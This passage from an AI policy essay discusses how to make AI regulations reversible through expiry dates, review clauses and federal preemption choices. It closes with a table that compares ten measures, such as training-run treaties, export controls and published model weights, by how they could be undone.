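Congress can pass a resolution to end a national emergency, but the president can veto it. The COVID-19 emergency, which began in March 2020, ended in April 2023 when President Biden signed such a resolution. In 2019, Trump vetoed a resolution to end the emergency he had declared at the Mexican border, and the House failed to override him. A time limit is a weak protection if the person who holds the power can also renew it.

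### Writing rules that people can reverse

An expiry date therefore works best when somebody else has to approve the renewal. It also means that the law lapses if a divided Congress does nothing. Suppose each two-year Congress has a 20 percent chance of passing a law on some AI question. A bad permanent law would last ten years on average before Congress fixed it. But a good law that expired after one Congress would have an 80 percent chance of lapsing. Expiry dates suit emergency orders, where a lapse returns people to ordinary law. They are riskier for a halt, because a sudden end could release the overhang.

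The date also has to match the speed of the technology. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a draft that would override state laws for three years, much less than the ten-year ban. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, said of a similar clause that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). At a doubling every four months, the length of task that AI can complete would grow about 500-fold in that time. Representative Lori Trahan's outline for the FRONTIER Act would instead let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one does. States could then make up for a weak federal law without waiting for Congress.

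A review clause requires officials to re-examine the evidence on a set date. It should specify who will do the review, when they must publish it, and what happens if they miss the deadline. Otherwise a slow review can prolong a restriction that nobody has decided to keep.

A regulator can update its definitions as training gets cheaper, whereas SB 1047's definitions couldn't keep up. The European Union's AI Act allows some updating of this kind, but Winter and Bullock point out that the act focuses on models instead of companies. As a result, it is often unclear whether a developer who modifies an old model has made a new one that carries its own duties. A legislature can let the regulator update such details and still decide which powers the regulator has.

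Rules need conditions for lifting limits as well as for imposing them. A law could suspend a model when testers find a specified danger and restore it once independent testers confirm the fix. A court could intervene if officials delayed. The virus pause had a rough version of this. Anthropic had to negotiate an end to the Fable order because the government had published no test for lifting it.

The table lists two measures from each of the five camps. Its entries are judgements, although some of the times come from the cases above or from the proposals.

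| Measure | What it keeps open | What it closes | How to reverse it | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Halt:** treaty limit on training runs | Building superintelligence later, or never | New large models and their benefits while it lasts | The United States and China agree to raise the limit, or a member leaves | A year's notice to leave, and possibly decades to agree |
| **Halt:** limits on AI research | A compute limit that still works | Discoveries, publications and careers | Governments lift the limits and researchers rebuild their teams | Several years |
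| **Pacing:** 60 to 90 day wait | Time to study a model before it helps build the next | A short head start for the developer | The wait runs out, or Congress repeals the law | Up to 90 days per model, and years for the law |
| **Pacing:** government power to block a model | A quick response to a dangerous model that its developer still controls | The developer's freedom to refuse | Officials lift the order, or Congress and the courts remove the power | 18 days for the Fable order, and probably years for the power |
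| **Building capacity:** reports and audits | Better-informed laws later | Some company secrecy | Legislators repeal the duty | About two years, judging by Colorado |
| **Building capacity:** secure model weights | The choice to release, withhold or withdraw a model | Some access for outside researchers | The developer publishes the weights | Hours |
| **Getting there first:** chip export controls | A longer American lead | Sales to China, and some trust | The government changes its rules | Months, though factories that China builds in response will remain |
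| **Getting there first:** a single national project | One decision that could slow all American development | Independent rivals and much outside scrutiny | The government breaks up the project | Years, or never if the project has gained decisive power |
| **No new restrictions:** ten-year ban on state AI laws | Developers' freedom from state rules | State experiments and protections | Congress repeals the ban, or it expires | Up to ten years |
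| **No new restrictions:** published model weights | Outside study, and use that nobody can cut off | Any recall of the model | Every holder deletes every copy | Probably never |
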